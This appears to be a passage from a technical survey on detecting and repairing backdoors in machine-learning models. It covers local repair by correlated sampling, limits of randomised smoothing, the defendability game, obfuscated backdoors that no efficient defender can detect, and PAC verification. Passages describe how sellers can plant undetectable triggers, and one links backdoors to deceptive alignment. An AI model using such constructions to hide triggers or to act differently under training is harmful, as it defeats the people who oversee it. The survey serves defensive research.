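If the model f is exactly right at both points, y equals h(x*). Otherwise the extrapolation magnifies the model's errors, because the two points are usually close together and far from x*. In 1,000 dimensions, their distances from x* are typically 0.9997 and 0.9986, and an error of e at each point can become an error of about 1,800e at x*.

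The defender discards a pair if r is more than 4n times the gap between the two distances. In high dimensions this leaves about 78% of pairs, and the defender takes the median of their estimates. Some of these estimates may be very wrong because a point fell where the seller had corrupted the model. But the seller could not predict the points, so if 1% of the model's answers and 1% of the true labels are off, only about 5% of the remaining pairs are spoiled, too few to move the median much.

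### What the repair saves

With 1,920 pairs, which take at most 3,840 queries, the answer is within the guaranteed distance of h(x*) with 99% confidence. This holds for every x*, including one the attacker chose, and the number of queries does not depend on n. In the terms used for whole-model repair, h is the canonical model.

Training needs more samples than repair because a linear function of n variables has n + 1 unknown coefficients. With only n samples, some non-zero linear function equals 0 at every sampled input, and adding any multiple of it to a solution doesn't change the fit. So a learner needs at least 1,001 samples in 1,000 dimensions, and at least 1,000,001 in a million dimensions.

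The repair itself uses no samples, but a careful buyer would use some to check that the model is accurate enough. If the model is within the required tolerance on all of 299 random samples, the buyer can be 95% confident that it is within tolerance on at least 99% of inputs. The number of samples needed for this check doesn't depend on n. For the Fourier repair, this kind of check eliminated the saving in samples, but here the saving remains and grows with the dimension.

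Instead of using correlated sampling, a defender could query the suspect model at several thousand random inputs and fit a linear function to its outputs with a method that tolerates outliers, such as minimising the sum of absolute errors. This also needs no new labels, and it repairs the whole model. But it needs more than n queries before it can make the first prediction, so the local repair is better for someone who needs few predictions or has to pay for each query.

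### The price in accuracy

The guarantee has strict conditions. For an error of at most δ at x*, the suspect model must be within δ/(20n) of the true label on at least 99% of inputs, and the true labels must be that close to a linear function on at least 99% of inputs. With n = 1,000 and δ = 0.1, the tolerance is 0.000005. A model accurate to within 0.001 would be excellent for most purposes, but for the same n the theorem would guarantee only that the repaired answer is within 20 of the true label.

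Much of the factor of 20 comes from cautious estimates in the proof. The factor of n is harder to avoid. Consider a cone of height 1 in 1,000 dimensions with x* at its tip, and let h be 1 minus the distance from the tip along the cone's axis. Then h is 1 at the tip but below 0.005 in 99% of the cone's volume, because that much of the volume lies close to the base. Suppose the model always answers 0. It is nearly right on 99% of inputs if the true function is h, and exactly right everywhere if the true function is 0. Queries to the model return 0 in both cases, so a defender without samples cannot tell whether the answer at the tip should be 0 or 1.

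Some regions, such as the unit ball, are easier. There, a defender could query a random point x, the opposite point −x, and the reflection of x across the line through the centre and x*. All three points are uniformly distributed, and a linear function's values at them determine its value at x*. Errors then typically grow by a factor of order √n, which is about 32 in 1,000 dimensions. Goldwasser and colleagues' method, however, works in any bounded convex region.

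The security guarantee still lets the seller choose where the repaired answer falls within δ of the true value. This matters when a small difference decides something, such as whether a tax return's risk score exceeds the audit threshold. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest adding a random offset to the answer and rounding down to a multiple of βδ, where the defender chooses β. The seller's choice of model then affects the result with probability at most about 1/β, but the error can be as large as (1 + β)δ. Limiting that probability to 1% means accepting an error bound about 100 times larger.

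### Removing the attacker's bias with a few samples

A second version of the repair deals with this bias more directly but needs some labelled samples. It works even if the model is malicious, as long as the noise in the true labels is benign, meaning that each label is h(x) plus random noise that does not depend on x, is as likely to be positive as negative, and is mostly smaller than δ/n.

To bias the basic repair, an attacker has to tilt the model, for example by very slightly raising its answers at points far from x* and lowering them at nearer points. Every line the defender draws then has a slightly wrong slope, always in the same direction. Taking the median doesn't remove this bias, because nearly all the estimates are off in the same way.

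In the improved repair, the defender draws a labelled sample (x, y), finds x′ on the same ray, and extrapolates from the true label at x and the model's answer at x′. This estimate contains the model's error at x′, multiplied by a large factor. To offset this, the defender measures the model's error on another labelled sample, multiplies that error by a factor with the same distribution as the first, and subtracts the result. The two scaled errors are independent and have the same distribution, so their difference is equally likely to be positive or negative, and the corrected estimates are symmetric around h(x*).

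The second sample must be new, because the difference between two quantities with the same distribution may not be symmetric around zero if the quantities are related. Suppose (X, Y) is equally likely to be (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (1, −1). X and Y are each equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, but X − Y is −1 two-thirds of the time and 2 otherwise.

The defender then has to combine the estimates, some of which may be wildly wrong. The standard method, the median of means, divides the estimates into batches, averages each batch and takes the median of the averages. This fails if a third of the estimates are huge outliers, since even with batches of two, five out of nine batches contain at least one. Goldwasser and colleagues instead take the median of each batch, which removes the outliers, and then average the medians. If the distribution is symmetric, the result is unbiased, so an attacker can make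 the answers more variable but cannot push their average up or down.

The improved repair uses about √n·ln n labelled samples, or 218 for n = 1,000, still far fewer than training needs. If n is large enough, a model accurate to within δ/n yields an answer accurate to within δ/n^(1/10), so the error grows by a factor of n^(9/10), only slightly better than n.

With the constants in the proof, the n^(1/10) bound holds only above about 10⁵¹ dimensions. The bound on the probability of a larger error is useless until there are more than 10¹⁷ samples, because it does not fall below 1 before then. The method may work much better in practice, but the theorem does not guarantee its precision at any realistic size. Its lack of bias does not depend on these constants.

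### Polynomials

The basic method extends to polynomials in much the same way as Lipton's does. For a polynomial of total degree d, Goldwasser and colleagues draw d + 1 points on a ray from x*, with each point uniformly distributed over the region. They fit a polynomial in one variable to the model's answers at these points and evaluate it at distance 0. They repeat this for many rays and take the median.

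Repair saves more samples for polynomials than for linear functions. A polynomial of degree 2 in 1,000 variables has 501,501 coefficients, and a learner needs about that many samples to determine them. Repairing one prediction takes no samples and fewer than 2,800 queries for 99% confidence.

However, the loss of accuracy is now of order (nd²)^d. For 1,000 variables, degree 2 and a target error of 0.1, the theorem requires a model accurate to within about 2 × 10⁻¹³ on at least 97.5% of inputs. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, with about seven significant digits, cannot represent answers near 1 that precisely.

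A better method could reduce this loss but not eliminate it. For even d, Goldwasser and colleagues compare the polynomial that is 0 everywhere with (1 − |x|²)^(d/2) in the n-dimensional unit ball, where |x| is the distance from the centre. The second polynomial equals 1 at the centre, but nearly all of the ball's volume is close to the surface, where the polynomial is smaller than n^(−d/4). A model that always answers 0 is therefore accurate whichever polynomial is correct, and no defender who relies on queries can tell whether the true value at the centre is 0 or 1. Any method that guarantees the true value must magnify errors by a power of n whose exponent grows in proportion to d.

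Vipul Arora and colleagues built a corrector for real polynomials in 2023, also as part of a test. Their corrector allows any distribution of inputs, but errors can grow by a factor of 2^(n^(O(d))), which is exponentially worse. They also assume that the model is nearly right at every input. A model with a backdoor doesn't meet that condition, and a buyer can't efficiently check whether a model meets it.

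### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing combines a model's answers to randomly altered copies of an input. It looks similar to these repairs, but its query points are all close to x*. It successfully defends an honestly trained model against outsiders who try to fool it by making small changes to an input. If the model is right at most points near x*, a majority vote among them gives the right answer even when the model is wrong at x* itself.

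A dishonest seller can make the model wrong at all the nearby points. In 1,000 dimensions, a ball of radius 0.1 around x* contains at most 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ of the volume of the unit ball. The seller can change the model's answer at every point in it without measurably affecting accuracy, and smoothing will then return the seller's answer with high confidence. Goldwasser and colleagues note that an attacker can do the same by poisoning the training data, even when the model is trained honestly.

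Correlated sampling avoids the problem because its points are spread over the whole region like ordinary inputs, so corrupting many of them would spoil the model's average accuracy. But a defender who uses distant inputs needs an exact rule that connects them to x*, and for most real tasks nobody knows such a rule. Smoothing assumes only that nearby inputs usually have the same label.

### How much the defender must know

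The repaired prediction is accurate only if the linear function h is also close to the true label at x*. The theorem allows up to 1% of the true labels to be far from h, and the repair returns approximately h(x*) in these cases too. If most tax returns follow a simple formula but a few honest taxpayers are exceptions, the repair removes the backdoor but also applies the formula to the exceptions. It can't distinguish the two because it doesn't use the true label of x*.

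The method also does not suit models that give only yes-or-no answers. If a model outputs "fraud" whenever a linear score exceeds some threshold, the answer changes at most once along any line. Two distant points with the same answer do not determine the answer at x*. The defender would need a model that outputs the score.

The defender must know how inputs are distributed as well as the rule for the labels. The sampling step can handle a non-uniform distribution if the defender knows its density and adjusts the distances along the ray to match. But if real inputs occupy only a thin part of the region, as photographs do among all possible grids of pixels, nearly all of the defender's queries will be unlike any real input. The model's measured accuracy doesn't measure its answers to those queries, and a seller can choose them freely.

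A small change in the set of possible inputs can make repair harder. *Local Correction of Linear Functions over the Boolean Cube* (Amireddy, Behera and colleagues, 2024) still considers linear functions with real values, but each input is a list of n bits, like the answers to n yes-or-no questions. The ray method doesn't work here because the inputs are the corners of a cube, and a line through one corner usually misses all the others.

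For these functions, no fixed number of queries is enough for every n. If we write the bits as +1 and −1, nearly all inputs have about as many of one as of the other. An attacker can therefore corrupt the model's answers on all the unbalanced inputs and barely reduce its accuracy. To find the answer for the input (1, 1, …, 1), a defender has to write that input as a weighted sum of nearly balanced inputs. Its entries add up to n, while those of a nearly balanced input add up to not much more than √n in absolute value, so the weights have to be large. With q queries, the weights need never exceed about q^q, up to a constant in the exponent. So q must be at least of order log n/log log n, a bound that Bafna, Srinivasan and Sudan proved in 2020. Amireddy and colleagues come close to this bound with a method that uses about log n queries, far fewer than the n + 1 samples that training needs.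 Their method works even if the model is wrong on nearly a quarter of inputs, but it requires the model's other answers to be exactly right.

Other functions may have rules of their own that a defender could use. Erata and colleagues built a program that searches for such rules automatically, and tested it on 80 mathematical functions. It found them for 43 functions when it could use only a few standard queries, such as x + r and x − r, and for 64 when a language model proposed new ones. One discovery was the first known rule for the sigmoid function, a common component of neural networks:

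σ(x) = σ(x + r)(σ(r) − 1) / (2σ(x + r)σ(r) − σ(x + r) − σ(r)).

A secure repair needs more than an identity like this. The program drew its test inputs from the interval between −10 and 10, and x + r is not uniformly distributed over that interval for a fixed x. An attacker who knows x could therefore corrupt the places where x + r is most likely to fall, as with linear functions. The researchers could also check each proposed rule against the known formulas for the 80 functions, but a buyer who needs a model for tax fraud has no such formula.

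## Checking a model or an input without relearning the function

A defender who lacks the exact rule that local repairs depend on can instead try to answer a yes-or-no question about the model or an input. Detecting a trigger in an incoming input requires no true labels, and for some classes of functions it takes very little computing time. Checking a supplier's claim that a model is accurate can take far fewer labelled samples than training, but it does not protect against backdoors.

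### A game with a random trigger

A defender who sees only the model can't recognise the backdoors of Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, therefore also give the defender the input that may be the trigger. Their game uses a class F of functions with answers 0 and 1:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution D of inputs and an original function f from F.
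2. Chance draws a trigger x* from D.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from F, which must differ from f at x* but on no more than a fraction ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a fresh random input or f* with x*, each with probability ½, and must accept the honest pair or reject the backdoored one.

The class F is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some defender wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker. The defender can read the whole description of the function and draw random inputs from D, but the only labels available are the suspect function's own answers. Because there are only two possible answers, a defender who correctly recognises a trigger also knows what f would have answered, so detection in this game also provides mitigation. The repairs of Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, by contrast, do not involve detecting whether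 anything is wrong.

In the threshold task, f* must also be a threshold function, so the attacker can only move the boundary past x*. With ε = 1%, this is possible only if x* falls within 1% of the boundary on either side, which happens with probability at most 2%. A defender who accepts everything loses only when this happens and the defender is given the backdoored pair, which occurs in at most 1% of games.

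This result requires a random trigger, because an attacker who could choose x* would pick an input next to the boundary. The game therefore fits a seller who has to serve whichever tax evader turns up, but not one who can choose clients with borderline returns.

The attacker must also commit to f before seeing x*. Otherwise, the defender may be able only to guess, even when F has a VC dimension of just 1. Suppose each function in F outputs 1 at a single input and 0 everywhere else. An attacker who knew x* in advance could choose the function with its 1 at x* as the original and one with its 1 at another random input as the backdoored version. Whether the function was original or backdoored, the defender would see a random function from F and an unrelated random input.

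### Relearning the function from its own answers

With unlimited computing time, whether a class is defendable depends almost entirely on its VC dimension d, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Christiano and colleagues prove that the best achievable confidence is between 1 − 15dε and 1 − ½(d − 1)ε, as long as these bounds are above the ½ that guessing achieves.

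Their defender adapts a voting method that Steve Hanneke and colleagues designed against poisoned training data. Given a suspect function and an input x′, the defender does the following:

1. Draw about 1/(5ε) random inputs and label them with the suspect function.
2. Predict the label of x′ from these examples alone.
3. Repeat with fresh inputs many times and take the majority prediction.
4. Reject if the majority differs from the suspect function's own answer at x′.

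The prediction step uses a method by David Haussler, Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth that, given m − 1 examples, is wrong on a random input with probability at most d/m. The defender keeps each batch of examples small because the predictor could learn the backdoor from a much larger one. Since f and f* differ on at most a fraction ε of inputs, a batch of 1/(5ε) contains none of the altered inputs at least 80% of the time. Its labels then match f exactly, and x* is an ordinary random input relative to f, so the method usually predicts f(x*).

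Suppose d = 10 and the backdoor affects one input in 100,000. Each vote uses 20,000 inputs. The defender wrongly rejects an honest pair at most 0.1% of the time, and with 2,000 votes misses a trigger at most slightly more than 0.2% of the time. The defence needs no true labels, but it evaluates the suspect model 40 million times to judge one input. It is also useful only against rare backdoors. For a class with a VC dimension of one million, the bound is no better than guessing unless the backdoor affects fewer than one input in 30 million.

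No defender can do much better in general. The attacker can take d inputs that the class can label in every way, give d − 1 of them probability ε each, and give the last one the remaining probability. If the attacker labels the d − 1 inputs at random and then flips the label of the trigger, the labels still look completely random, so the defender can only guess on these inputs and loses half the games in which one of them comes up.

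Christiano and colleagues also describe a defence that doesn't train on examples. The defender picks a random function h from the class, with a probability that shrinks exponentially as h disagrees more with the suspect function, and rejects x′ if h and the suspect function disagree on it. Changing the suspect function on a fraction ε of inputs barely affects these probabilities, so f and f* lead to almost the same distribution of h. This defence needs one draw instead of thousands of votes, but its bound on the chance of losing is worse by a logarithmic factor.

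### Defence in polynomial time

The prediction method of Haussler and colleagues takes exponential time. If an efficient PAC learner exists for the class, the defender can use it to make the predictions instead, and about 920 votes are enough for 99% confidence. Every efficiently learnable class is therefore efficiently defendable if ε is small enough.

The converse is false, at least in an idealised model where every program can read a shared table of random bits. Consider 2ⁿ functions on n-bit inputs, each taking its answers from a different part of the table. No efficient learner can learn them, because seeing a function's answers on some inputs doesn't help it predict the rest. But any two of these functions differ on about half the inputs, so the attacker has no f* close enough to f. A defender can therefore win by accepting everything.

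Because a class in which no attack is possible is not a very satisfying example, Christiano and colleagues also let each function have one exceptional input, whose answer is written into the function's description. This makes an attack always possible, but the defender can read the description and reject x′ if it is the exception. The researchers conjecture that ordinary cryptographic functions could replace the random table.

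### The depth of a leaf in a decision tree

Decision trees are a more natural example. A decision tree asks about one input bit at a time, and each answer leads to another question or to a leaf that gives the final output. Suppose that all n-bit inputs are equally likely and that every tree in the class has at most s leaves. Christiano and colleagues defend this class by counting the questions the tree asks about x′:

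1. Evaluate the suspect tree at x′ and count the different bits it reads on the way to a leaf. This is the depth k.
2. Compute 2⁻ᵏ, the fraction of all inputs that reach that leaf.
3. Reject x′ if this fraction is at most δ/s, and accept it otherwise.

An honest tree rarely causes a false alarm. It has at most s leaves, so the probability that a random input reaches a leaf that receives at most a δ/s fraction of the inputs is at most s · δ/s = δ.

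A trigger x* probably reaches a deep leaf in f* if ε is small enough. Suppose x* reaches a leaf at depth k in f and one at depth k* in f*. Every input that agrees with x* on the bits read along both paths reaches the same two leaves, so f and f* differ on all of these inputs, as they do on x*. These inputs make up at least a fraction 2^(−k−k*) of all inputs, and f and f* differ on at most a fraction ε, so 2^(−k−k*) ≤ ε. Because the attacker chose f before x* was drawn at random, the leaf in f is shallow, with 2⁻ᵏ > δ/s, with probability at least 1 − δ. Then 2^(−k*) < εs/δ. If ε < δ²/s², this bound is below δ/s, so the defender rejects x*.

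For example, suppose the original function is the majority vote of the first three bits, which a tree with six leaves can compute by reading two or three bits. At the leaf that x* reaches, the attacker adds a chain that reads 30 more bits and flips the answer only if they all match those of x*. The tree now has 36 leaves, and x* reaches one at depth 32 or 33. If the class allows up to 100 leaves and δ is 1%, the defender rejects any input that reaches a leaf at depth 14 or more, including x*.

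The check needs no samples and no queries at other inputs, and it takes about as long as evaluating the tree once. By comparison, Christiano and colleagues know of no polynomial-time algorithm that learns small decision trees from random samples, even when the inputs are uniformly distributed. The Goldreich-Levin search can help learn them from queries, but known algorithms for learning trees generally need at least order n examples or queries.

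However, the guarantee covers only extremely rare backdoors, with ε below one in 100 million in the example. If the attacker adds only ten questions, the trigger's leaf is at depth 12 or 13 and the defender accepts it. The theorem doesn't cover this backdoor because it affects at least one input in 8,192. Ruling out every backdoor too common for the theorem would take about 300 million labelled samples, even if the original function were perfect. The proof also needs uniform inputs, because when bits are correlated, the inputs on which the trees differ may be far rarer than the number of bits read would imply.

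Christiano and colleagues call this defence mechanistic because it examines how the function computes its answer. They hope for similar defences for Boolean formulas, which combine input bits with AND and OR. The obvious approach is to look for a gate that receives a combination of values it would rarely receive on random inputs. This fails on a formula found by Thomas Read, which differs from "the last two bits are both 1" on just one input, yet every gate in it receives each combination of values on at least an eighth of random inputs. Whether an efficient defence exists for formulas of polynomial size is an open question.

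### Obfuscated circuits

Boolean circuits of polynomial size can carry out any efficient computation on n bits. Christiano and colleagues prove that the class of these circuits is not efficiently defendable if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. An indistinguishability obfuscator rewrites a program without changing its answers, so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two equivalent programs of the same size was the original. Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai constructed one in 2021 whose security rests on well-studied assumptions.

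The attacker starts with a pseudorandom function, whose answers look like coin tosses to anyone without its secret key. The original f is an obfuscated program that contains the key. After learning x*, the attacker makes a "punctured" key, which gives the right answer everywhere except at x* and reveals nothing about the answer there. The backdoored f* is an obfuscated program that contains the punctured key and the wrong answer for x*.

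The proof compares both programs with a third, which has the punctured key and the right answer hard-coded. The third program computes the same function as f, so the obfuscation makes the two indistinguishable. The third program differs from f* in a single hard-coded bit, and the right value of that bit looks random to anyone who has only the punctured key. No efficient defender can therefore do noticeably better than guessing.

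The only obstacle is computing time. If n = 128 and each circuit can be described in a million bits, the VC dimension is at most a million. Without a time limit, the voting defence would lose fewer than one game in 10³⁰.

A defender who had the original key could compute the right answer at x* and compare it with the model's output. Christiano and colleagues suggest that access to the training process might help in a similar way with trained models. They think ordinary training is unlikely to produce this exact construction, but find it much more plausible that a trained model is hard to interpret in a looser sense. Kaneko's reconstruction method does not overcome the barrier, because it requires a trigger rule that can be learned efficiently.

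Their interest in backdoors comes from deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system cooperates only when it detects signs of training. The analogy is imperfect, since such behaviour need not work for a randomly chosen trigger. They also doubt defences based on relearning, because a similar learning process would have produced the deception.

### Checking a supplier's claim of accuracy

A client who has bought a model may want to know whether it is about as accurate as a model of its kind can be. Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2020), in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*, call this task PAC verification. A provider trains a model and exchanges messages with a client, who has some labelled samples but not enough to train one. The client ends by accepting a model or rejecting the provider. The protocol must meet two conditions for a class H of functions, each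 with probability at least 1 − δ:

- Completeness: if the provider is honest, the client accepts a model with error at most opt + ε, where opt is the lowest error of any function in H.
- Soundness: whatever a dishonest provider does, even with unlimited computing power, the client does not accept a model with a higher error.

Both conditions concern average error, so a seller could take an accurate model, plant a backdoor that affects one input in a million, and pass the check. PAC verification protects against a lazy or incompetent supplier, or one with bad data, but not against the backdoors in the defendability game.

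In the realizable case, where opt is 0, the client only has to measure the model's error on fresh samples. With ε = 10%, the client can accept a model if it is wrong on at most 9% of about 11,500 samples. This test rejects a model with an error above 10%, and accepts one with an error of at most 8%, with at least 90% confidence in each case. In general, checking needs only on the order of 1/ε² samples, while learning needs at least on the order of d/ε, so for a fixed ε the number of samples the client saves grows without limit as d increases.

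The agnostic case is harder because the client doesn't know opt. A model that is wrong on 15% of inputs may be excellent or poor compared with the rest of its class. The client can easily measure the model's error rate but also needs evidence that no other function in H does much better.

### A threshold for every district

Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues provide this evidence for threshold functions with a short certificate. Suppose a tax office gives each return a risk score between 0 and 1 and wants to label all returns above some threshold as fraud. The provider points out that 10% of all returns are fraudulent with scores below 0.4, and another 10% are honest with scores of at least 0.6. A threshold of 0.4 or more misses all the fraud in the first group, and a lower threshold wrongly flags all the honest returns in the second. So every threshold has an error of at least 10%, and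 the client can confirm this by estimating the two percentages from samples.

A certificate of this kind always exists for half of the lowest possible error, but not always for more. The guarantee is therefore weaker than the definition above, and allows an error of up to 2·opt + ε. For a single threshold, checking the certificate takes about as many samples as learning the threshold.

The saving appears when there are d districts, each with its own threshold. This class has VC dimension d. The provider sends a certificate for each district, so the client must check about 2d claimed percentages. Estimating them separately would take at least on the order of d samples. The client instead runs an identity test, which checks whether samples come from a fully specified distribution and needs only about √d samples, up to logarithmic factors.

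An identity test can work with so few samples because it counts repeated values. Suppose a provider claims that 10,000 values are equally likely. Among 1,000 samples, the client expects about 50 pairs with the same value if the claim is true, but about 100 pairs if only half of the values occur. The samples include fewer than a tenth of the 10,000 values, which is too few to estimate each value's probability.

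Learning the district thresholds takes at least order d samples. Up to logarithmic factors, the same bound holds even for a learner allowed an error of 2·opt + ε, and for a client estimating opt without a provider. So the saving comes from the provider's certificate, not from the looser target.

Mutreja and Shafer (2026), in *PAC Verification of Statistical Algorithms*, remove the factor of 2 and handle a richer class, in which each function assigns 1 to points in up to d intervals of the line and 0 to all others. The provider divides the line into d/ε pieces of equal probability and reports how common each label is in each piece. A union of d intervals has at most 2d endpoints, so it cuts through at most 2d pieces, whose total probability is at most 2ε. The reported frequencies are therefore enough to find a nearly optimal function. The client checks these frequencies with an identity test,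 using on the order of √d·log(1/δ)/ε^2.5 samples.

The client's saving requires the provider to take many more samples. The identity test may reject a description that is only roughly right, so an honest provider needs a very precise one, which takes on the order of d²/ε⁴ samples. With d = 10,000 intervals and ε = 10%, ignoring constants and logarithms, the client needs about 32,000 samples instead of the million that learning takes, but the provider needs about a trillion.

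### Limits on the saving

Mutreja and Shafer also prove that the saving in the agnostic case is at most quadratic in d. For every class of VC dimension d, a client who must allow for any distribution needs at least (C√d − c)/ε² samples, where C and c are constants. Learning takes order d/ε² samples, so verification can at best reduce the factor of d to √d.

The proof uses d equally likely inputs that the class can label in every possible way. In one case, all labels are fair coin tosses, so every function has an error of ½. In the other, one label is slightly more likely for each input, and some function in the class has an error below ½. A client who never sees the same input twice can't distinguish the two cases, and repeats become likely only after about √d samples. The provider's help doesn't remove this limit, because a dishonest provider in the second case can behave exactly like an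 honest one in the first.

For some classes, checking a model takes almost as many samples as learning one. Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues construct a class of VC dimension about d on a set of order d² inputs, in which every function labels exactly half of the inputs 0. Suppose the true label is always 1. The best function in the class then puts its zeros on the least likely inputs, and finding those inputs takes at least order d samples, even with a provider's help. Learning takes the same number up to a logarithmic factor. The lower bound applies only if the client must accept a function from the class. Without that restriction, the client in this example could always answer 1 and never be wrong.

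The client's knowledge of the distribution can matter as much as the class. Mutreja and Shafer give an example that amounts to n people in unknown pairs, where each sample reveals one random pair. Finding nearly all the pairs takes order n samples. If a provider supplies a full list, the client needs only order log(1/δ)/ε samples to check that the pairs drawn are on it, because every false pair displaces true ones. If people can instead have any number of links up to some fixed limit, and some have none, the list can include false links without leaving out true ones. The client can detect these false links only through repeats among its samples, which takes order √n samples.

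Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto (2026), in *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers*, observe that the client only needs to check that no function in H has a noticeably different error under the provider's described distribution than under the true one. This reduces the number of samples for d intervals to order √d/ε², which matches the lower bound. They also give the first partial saving for unions of k disjoint rectangles in n dimensions, which take order k^(6/7)·logⁿ(k) samples to verify for fixed ε. But even in two dimensions, and ignoring constants, the logarithmic factor cancels this saving until k exceeds about 10²⁴.

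Most practical training methods aren't guaranteed to reach nearly optimal error. Mutreja and Shafer therefore also let a client check that a model is about as good as one a particular algorithm would produce on average. The check works for algorithms that use the data only to estimate averages to within some precision τ. If each round of estimates divides the possible inputs into d groups, running the algorithm takes at least order d/τ² samples, while checking a provider's estimates takes order √d/τ², up to logarithmic factors.

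### Letting the provider ask the questions

A provider can also remove a client's need for query access. The Goldreich-Levin search for large Fourier coefficients needs answers at chosen inputs. In whole-model repair, the defender gets these answers from the suspect model. In the protocol of Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues, the client has only random labelled samples and asks the provider for the true labels at other inputs.

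Because the provider may lie, the client arranges the questions so that its own samples already answer a random part of them. If the provider lies often enough in one round to spoil the search for coefficients of size τ, the client catches a lie with probability at least τ/(4n), where n is the number of input bits, so on the order of (n/τ)·log(1/δ) rounds are enough. The client then estimates the coefficients from its own samples, as in the repair.

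This saves computing time if noisy parities are as hard to learn from random samples as cryptographers assume. The proof does not show a saving in samples. It requires uniform inputs and a provider who can obtain the true label of any input, including bit strings that would never occur in a real tax return.

*Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution* (2025) applies spot checks to a different task, estimating how much each training example influenced a model. The provider runs the computationally intensive evaluations, and the client repeats a small random sample of them. This reduces the client's work from order 1/ε³ to order 1/ε², up to logarithmic factors, because the final estimate can tolerate the few false results the spot checks might miss.

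## Classification: what robust training costs, and why answering later adds little

An honest trainer has no backdoor to remove, but outsiders can still search the published model for mistakes. The trainer can guard against this by training a model that withstands attacks from the start, but for some tasks this takes far more samples than ordinary training. A defender could instead wait for the attacker's input before working out an answer. In classification this adds little, because a defender who can handle a single input this way can also build a flagging rule in advance with about the same total resources.

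### The price of a robust model

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) gave the first proof that robust training can need many more samples than ordinary training, whatever the learning algorithm. In its main example, each input has d numerical features and a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The input is yθ plus independent Gaussian noise with mean zero and standard deviation σ in each feature, where θ is an unknown vector of length about √d. The two classes therefore have means θ and −θ. An attacker may change each feature of an input by at most ε. A model's robust error is the probability that some allowed change to a random input makes the model misclassify it.

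One sample is enough for an accurate model if σ is at most a small constant times d^(1/4). The learner multiplies the sample's features by its label to get a vector w, and classifies a new input x by the sign of w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d. Suppose there are 10,000 features, each entry of θ is 1 or −1, and σ = 5. Each feature alone predicts the label poorly, but the sum is typically about 10,000 toward the correct label, with a standard deviation of about 2,600. The model is therefore wrong on far fewer than 1% of ordinary inputs.

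The same model is easy to attack. The entries of w are mostly noise from the training sample and have an average size of about 4. An attacker who changes every feature by ¼ in the worst direction can shift the sum by about 10,200, enough to reverse the answer about half the time. Averaging w over three samples removes enough noise to bring the robust error below 1%. With 100 million features and σ = 50, one sample still gives good ordinary accuracy, but this learner needs about 120 samples for a robust model.

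In general, a constant times ε²√d samples are enough when ε is between about d^(−1/4)/4 and ¼. Schmidt and colleagues also prove that if σ is a constant times d^(1/4), every learner with fewer than a constant times ε²√d/log d samples has a robust error of almost ½, about the same as a model that always gives the same label.

The lower bound holds because a few samples give very little information about any single feature. In the proof, θ is random, with standard normal entries. After n samples, the best estimate of an entry is typically about √n/σ in size, and the largest of the d estimates is greater by a factor of order √(log d). If the largest is below ε, the attacker can subtract the estimate of θ from inputs labelled +1 and add it to inputs labelled −1. The two classes then look the same to anyone who knows only the n samples. The attacker needs to know the training samples but not the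 model.

Not every task has this gap. In a second example, Schmidt and colleagues let each feature be +1 or −1, with a slight tendency towards one value in each class. One sample again gives good ordinary accuracy, and linear classifiers again need many more samples to be robust. But a learner that rounds every feature to +1 or −1 before classifying undoes any change smaller than 1, so one sample is enough for robustness too. This may explain why researchers had more success with MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits whose pixels are nearly all black or white. On the colour photographs of CIFAR-10, a network trained on attacked images correctly classified the whole attacked training set but only 47% of attacked test images, compared with 87% of ordinary ones. Schmidt and colleagues suggest that the dataset may be too small.

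Yair Carmon and colleagues showed in 2019 that the extra data in the Gaussian example do not need labels. A model trained on the few labelled samples can label many more inputs, and a learner can average those to get a robust model. The gap is therefore only in labelled samples, and a defender with plenty of unlabelled inputs may be able to close it.

### Seeing the test inputs before answering

For general classes of functions, much less is known about how many samples it takes to train a robust model. Omar Montasser, Steve Hanneke and Nathan Srebro proved in 2019 that every class with finite VC dimension d has a robust learner, whatever changes the attacker may make to an input, as long as the learner knows which changes are possible. Sometimes the learner has to output a function from outside the class. According to *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023), the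 best known bound on the number of samples was still exponential in d.

The bound is far better for a learner who sees the test inputs before answering, a setting called transductive learning. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021), in *Transductive Robust Learning Guarantees*, give the learner n labelled training samples and n unlabelled test inputs, which the attacker has already altered. Suppose the attacker can move an input by a distance of at most γ. The learner looks for a function in the class that meets two conditions:

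- It gives the correct label to every training input and to everything within γ of it.
- It gives each test input the same label as everything within γ of it, whatever that label is.

The second condition makes the attack harmless. The altered input lies within γ of the original, so the function gives both the same label, even though the learner never sees the original. The originals are ordinary random inputs, so the usual error bounds for a class of VC dimension d apply to them.

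Suppose a tax office classifies returns by a risk score between 0 and 1, and taxpayers can shift their scores by up to 0.01. The learner picks a cut-off that fits the training labels and is more than 0.01 from every score in the training set and the new batch. Then no taxpayer in the batch can have crossed the cut-off by shifting their score.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the error on the altered test inputs is at most (d log₂(2n) + log₂(1/δ))/n. When d = 10, about 15,600 labelled samples and as many test inputs are enough to keep the error to 1% with 99% confidence. The guarantee holds only if some function in the class is perfectly robust to changes of up to 2γ, twice what the attacker can make. In the tax example, this means that no genuine score can lie within 0.02 of the true cut-off. If no function is that robust, the error can be up to twice the best achievable robust error at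 distance 2γ, plus a term of order √(d/n).

In ordinary learning, a transductive learner can easily be turned into a fixed model that stores the training set and, for each new input, runs the transductive learner on a test batch made up of that input and half of the training set. This doesn't work under attack. The transductive guarantee limits the fraction of errors in a batch where the attacker has to fool the learner on many inputs to do much damage. If the rest of the batch comes from the training set, the attacker can concentrate on the new input. Montasser and colleagues conclude that robust learning may be inherently easier when the learner sees the test inputs first, but they do not prove it. *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* leaves open whether a fixed model could match the transductive guarantee if it, too, only had to compete with functions robust at distance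 2γ.

### Arbitrary inputs and the right to abstain

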